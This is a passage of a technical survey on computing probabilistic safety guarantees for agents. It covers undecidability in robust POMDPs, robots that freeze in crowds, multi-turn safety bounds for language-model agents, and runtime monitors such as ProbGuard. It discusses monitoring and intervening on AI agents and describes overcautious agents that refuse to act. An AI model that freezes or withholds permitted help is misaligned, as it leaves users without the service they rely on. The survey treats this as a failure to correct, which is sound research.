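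When the guarantee is a given probability of safety, the exact belief matters as well as its support, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. With the sensor that is right 80% of the time, repeated readings of "attentive" take the belief from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.94, 0.985 and so on, and it never returns to an earlier value. A program could check whether any policy meets the target over longer and longer periods. If no policy can stay safe for 1,000 days with probability 95%, none can stay safe forever with that probability, so the program would eventually rule out every impossible target. But an achievable target passes every check, so the program would never finish confirming it. The theorem shows that no other program can always decide whether a target is achievable.

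Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that computing exact values over unlimited time is already undecidable for ordinary POMDPs, whose probabilities are known. The hidden state therefore makes the problem undecidable even without an uncertainty set.

The linear-time results also depend on counting every corner of the uncertainty set as part of the input, as Latha and colleagues do. A set that gives each response probability an interval can have 1,260 corners for a single action with 10 possible responses, and about 1.8 million with 20. Listing the corners could therefore take longer than solving the original problem seems to require.

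Guarantees of usefulness can also be hard to compute. In their companion paper on rewards, Latha and colleagues prove that when part of the state is hidden, it is undecidable whether a policy can guarantee a given long-run average reward. If later rewards count for less, a program can approximate the best guaranteed value as closely as the designer likes. The program will eventually confirm any target below that value but may run for ever if the target equals it, so a designer who can accept a slightly lower target loses little.

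### Checking one policy

Whether any suitable policy exists is undecidable, but checking one finite-state controller is much easier because the agent's choices are fixed and only nature's remain. Brice and colleagues cite a method that evaluates a fixed policy for a robust POMDP by converting the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, with no hidden state. A 10-node controller in a 380-state model gives only 3,800 state-node pairs. Grand-Clément proved that even this check can be intractable for general uncertainty sets, but checking a controller against a short list of complete user models is easy.

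A designer can therefore produce a controller by any method, including trial and error, and then prove that it meets the limit. If the search finds no such controller, the designer cannot tell whether no safe policy exists, whether the controller needed more memory, or whether the search stopped too early.

Finite memory also limits what the agent can do. A deterministic controller needs at least 13 nodes to send exactly 12 prompts and then stop, unless it can infer from its observations how many prompts it has sent. With five nodes, it must either stop after at most four prompts or keep prompting forever.

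Random choices can partly replace memory. Suppose a controller has one node for prompting and one for silence, and after each prompt it switches permanently to silence with probability 7.6%. If each prompt carries a risk of 0.004, the controller meets the 5% limit on average and sends about 13 prompts per user on average. But it can't control how many prompts each person receives. About 8% of users get only one, and about 9% get more than 30 if treatment lasts long enough.

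### Planning for a fixed period

Most courses of medicine end, so a designer may not need a guarantee that lasts forever. Over a fixed number of steps, the agent can have only finitely many histories, so the problem becomes decidable. Brice and colleagues prove that this fixed-length problem is PSPACE-complete for multi-environment POMDPs, in which one of several user models is true throughout. It is also PSPACE-complete for a single known POMDP, so disagreement between experts does not put the problem in a harder class.

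The proof rests on two observations. First, with n user models, the agent never needs to choose at random among more than n fixed plans. Second, a program can evaluate a plan without storing all of it. It can guess one action at a time, compute the expected reward of that part of the plan under each model, keep those n numbers and erase the rest.

This saves memory but not time. Suppose that each day a reminder agent chooses between prompting and silence, then receives one of two signals. A plan must specify an action for every sequence of signals. A one-week plan has 127 such decisions, and a 30-day plan has more than a billion.

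Brice and colleagues also tested a faster algorithm that uses more memory. On a robot navigation problem with 48 states and two possible models, it planned two steps in 0.02 seconds, while the algorithm of Bovy and colleagues took 304 seconds. Planning six steps took 15 minutes. If the time kept growing at that rate, seven steps would take about three and a half hours and 12 steps more than 200 years. The algorithm handled a problem with 574 states and 35 models, but only for five steps. The longest plan it found for any problem had seven steps. A guarantee for a month of reminders is possible in theory, but this exact method is far from computing one for a detailed user model.

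Shortening the period also leaves out harm that occurs after it ends. The agent with the reliable pill box could schedule a reminder for three hours ahead and not cancel it. If the plan ends after two hours, this would count as safe. The designer can prevent this by requiring the plan to end in a situation where the agent can safely stay silent from then on. Checking that requirement takes some further analysis of what happens after the plan.

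For rewards, the loss from stopping early is easier to calculate. If each step counts 95% as much as the one before, the first seven steps carry only 30% of the total weight. Covering 95% of it takes 59 steps.

### The freezing robot

A reminder agent that sends no prompts at all has a similar problem to a robot that freezes in a crowd, which robotics researchers have studied since at least 2010. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) reports that, above a certain level of complexity, the robot's planner classifies every path through the crowd as unsafe. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) adds that the robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

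For example, a robot with a radius of 0.2 metres meets a person with a radius of 0.3 metres walking down the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide. The person may drift sideways by up to half a metre per second. One second ahead, the robot's centre must be at least a metre from the middle of the corridor, which leaves it a strip 0.8 metres wide on each side. Three seconds ahead, the person's centre could be anywhere in a band 3 metres wide, and no safe strip remains. A planner that needs a path guaranteed safe for three seconds therefore keeps the robot where it is, even though people routinely pass each other in such corridors.

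More accurate forecasts help in this example but do not remove the problem. The 2018 paper *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* reports the argument that even perfect prediction of each person is not enough without a model of cooperation. A robot 0.4 metres wide cannot get through 0.3-metre gaps between people walking side by side, however exactly it knows their paths. A person could get through because the others would make room.

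Trautman and Krause's line of work addresses this problem by predicting the paths of the robot and the people together. In the 2015 paper, a statistical model called interacting Gaussian processes gives higher probability to combinations of paths in which everyone helps to avoid a collision. In the corridor, if the robot keeps to the right and the person can be relied on not to step towards it, the robot's centre has a clear strip 1.3 metres wide at any time ahead. The planner can then find a path again without a higher limit on risk.

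But the safety of that path now depends on the assumption that the person will make way, and someone looking at a phone may not. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) therefore compares five navigation methods in simulated crowds that react to the robot and in crowds that avoid only other people. This comparison can reveal a planner that is safe only because everyone else gets out of its way. The drone that reduced the confidence assigned to its forecasts when a walker behaved unexpectedly offers a compromise, since it relied on a model of the person only while the model predicted well.

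A useful test also has to measure more than collisions, because a robot that never moves causes none but times out on every trip. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) reports success, collision and timeout rates separately. Its simulation puts 20 people in a square with sides of 12 metres, or about one person for every 7 square metres. Results at one density may not hold at another, and *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds report neither controlled densities nor tests at densities outside the training range. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain from modelling cooperation would remain in a denser crowd.

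A reminder agent can rely on accommodation too. If each message asks the person to check the pill box first, and this halves a careless user's risk from 0.031 to 0.0155, the 5% limit allows three prompts instead of one. A designer would have to show that careless users do check, because the assumption matters most for them.

### Multiplying safety over a conversation

Agents built on language models usually lack an explicit model of their environment that gives the probability of each reply a customer might make, so the methods above can't be applied. A designer can still test how the agent behaves in a single turn and try to derive a guarantee for the whole conversation from the results.

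If the next turn is safe with probability at least p from every safe point in the conversation, then k turns are all safe with probability at least pᵏ. The turns need not be independent, because the minimum of p applies whatever safe turns came before. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly pᵏ falls as k grows.

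| Turns | Bound if each turn is at least 95% safe | Safety per turn needed for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 99.8% |

With a 95% safety guarantee per turn and an overall target of 90%, the agent would have to stop after two turns. Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible in general, because in some systems each turn carries a separate 5% risk.

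An average of 95% per turn would not justify even this bound. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half of the time, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The true chance is 50% if both succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. The averages are correct in both cases, but they do not show how the steps are connected.

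Asking the agent how confident it is does not solve this. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task.

### What multi-turn certificates add

Liu and colleagues try to improve on multiplication by assuming more about how conversations develop. Their method groups similar points in a conversation into clusters, called modes, and bounds turns that stay in a mode separately from turns that change it. In their example of 20 turns, simple multiplication at 90% per turn gives a bound of 12%. If turns within a mode are 98% safe, changes of mode are 70% safe, and the mode changes only three times, the bound is

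0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 24%

This bound is twice as high, though still too low for most purposes. It also depends on how many times the conversation changes direction. With six changes, the bound would be 9%, lower than simple multiplication gives. The user can influence the number of changes, so a limit on it is partly an assumption about the user.

The paper also proposes a property called safety persistence. It requires that at each turn, with probability at least β, the conversation stays safe and keeps a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region. The bound is then βᵏ, which the paper presents as an improvement when β is higher than p. By the paper's own definitions, however, β cannot be higher than the true worst-case p, because staying safe is part of what β measures. If β appears higher in practice, one of the estimates must be wrong. Persistence may make safety easier to estimate,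 but the bound still shrinks with every turn.

The theorems are proven, but their inputs are estimated from samples. The experiments used 100 samples per mode. If all 100 independent samples are safe, the 95% lower confidence bound on the probability that a turn is safe is 97.0%, which falls to 55% over 20 turns. Showing 90% safety over 20 turns at the same confidence level would take at least 569 samples without a failure, even if one could sample from the worst point in the conversation.

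Above all, the certificate covers only small edits to a set of reference messages, up to five characters in the main experiments. This includes some typing errors, but not a customer who rephrases a request or changes their mind. Liu and colleagues state that the formal guarantee does not cover changes in meaning. In their tests on six models, the observed rate of safe conversations was always above the certified bound, which is consistent with the theorem but does not extend the certificate to the messages people actually write.

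### Predicting trouble while the agent runs

Instead of certifying an agent in advance, an operator can watch it and intervene when a violation becomes likely. ProbGuard, a system described by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, learns a model for this purpose from records of earlier runs. It works in four steps:

1. Experts choose yes-or-no features that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one state.
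2. The program counts how often one state follows another. In one example, the stove was off with the robot in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 times, which gives a probability of about 17%.
3. It adds a small number to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, so that an event missing from the records does not get a probability of zero.
4. During a new run, it calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state, and it intervenes if this falls below a chosen threshold.

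The result is a Markov chain, which has no separate actions because the agent's usual choices are already part of the recorded transitions.

In the household tests, prompting the agent again after a ProbGuard warning cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as before. A stricter version that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but reduced the number of completed tasks further. If an unmonitored agent finished 70 tasks in 100 and behaved unsafely in 20, the milder version would finish about 56 and behave unsafely in about seven. Whether the added safety justifies the lost tasks depends on how serious the harm is. In driving simulations, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 16 seconds ahead without false alarms, and up to 39 seconds ahead with stricter thresholds.

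ProbGuard's probability is an estimate. Wang and colleagues analyse how many records are needed for the learned chain to be close to the true one, but their analysis makes standard statistical assumptions and requires the chosen features to capture everything relevant to the next step. By the earlier bound, an error of one percentage point per step can add up to 50 points over 50 steps. Interventions also change the agent's behaviour, so records made without them may not describe a run after ProbGuard has intervened. A kitchen model with features only for the stove and the robot doesn't predict whether a person will turn the stove back on.

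### Dividing the guarantee between layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the problem into parts that engineers can check separately. In an assume-guarantee design, each part's guarantee holds provided the part before it has met its own. The paper's example is a robot that visits residents in three rooms to check on them and bring water.

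The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules, before the robot observes anything. It would reject a visit during rest hours. The second checks whether the robot may act in the situation it finds, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls speed and distance while the robot moves. If U, O and F stand for the promises of the three layers, the chain rule of probability gives

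Pr(all three hold) = Pr(U) × Pr(O, given U) × Pr(F, given U and O)

If each factor is at least 0.98, the product is at least 0.94. When only the separate probabilities of U, O and F are known, subtracting the sum of their failure probabilities from 1 also gives a lower bound of 0.94 here. The calculation does not require independence, but it covers only one plan. If the same bound held for each of 30 plans in a month, whatever had happened before, the lower bound on the probability that all 30 avoid failure would be 16%. Dividing the agent into layers shows more clearly where a failure could arise, but it does not change how risk accumulates.

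Bensalem and colleagues claim that a single layer cannot be enough, because the facts needed for the three checks become available at different times. This is a good reason not to rely on checking only the agent's text. Their claim that exactly three layers are necessary is weaker, because they count any single component that checks at all three stages as containing three layers.

The design remains a proposal. The paper lists three obstacles to using it: estimating the probabilities from records that are not independent, keeping the promises valid as conditions change, and extending the design to several agents. The three promises in the example also don't cover the resident's response. The robot can deliver the water as promised, but the resident may not drink it.

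### What would change the answer

Designers can currently compute a useful guarantee when the user model is small and the period is short, or when they already have a controller to check. None of the methods covered here provides a useful guarantee for a language-model agent in open conversation with a real person.

Better algorithms could make more of the decidable questions practical to answer, though the undecidable ones would remain undecidable. For a reminder service, the most helpful advance would be a program that computes two numbers for a 30-day course with a realistic user model: the reward that a safe controller guarantees and an upper limit on the reward of any safe policy. If both were close to zero, the designer would know that the users or the risk limit forced the agent to stay silent. If they were far apart, a better search might still help. The program would also need to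 handle users whose unknown habits are linked and stay fixed. Latha and colleagues list non-rectangular uncertainty sets as future work.

The conclusion about robots in crowds would change if a planner that relies on people's cooperation kept both its collision and timeout rates low in trials at several fixed crowd densities, with some people told to ignore the robot. The conclusion about monitors such as ProbGuard would change if they reduced unsafe behaviour by a similar amount, with almost no loss of completed tasks, in tests with people whose replies were not in the training records.

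Language-model agents need a single-turn bound that covers changes in meaning as well as spelling. Liu and colleagues say that their framework could use such a bound if one existed. The bound would also have to be very strong, because a 95% guarantee over 50 turns requires each turn to be at least 99.9% safe from the worst point the conversation can reach. Showing that by sampling would take about 2,900 independent trials from that point without a failure.
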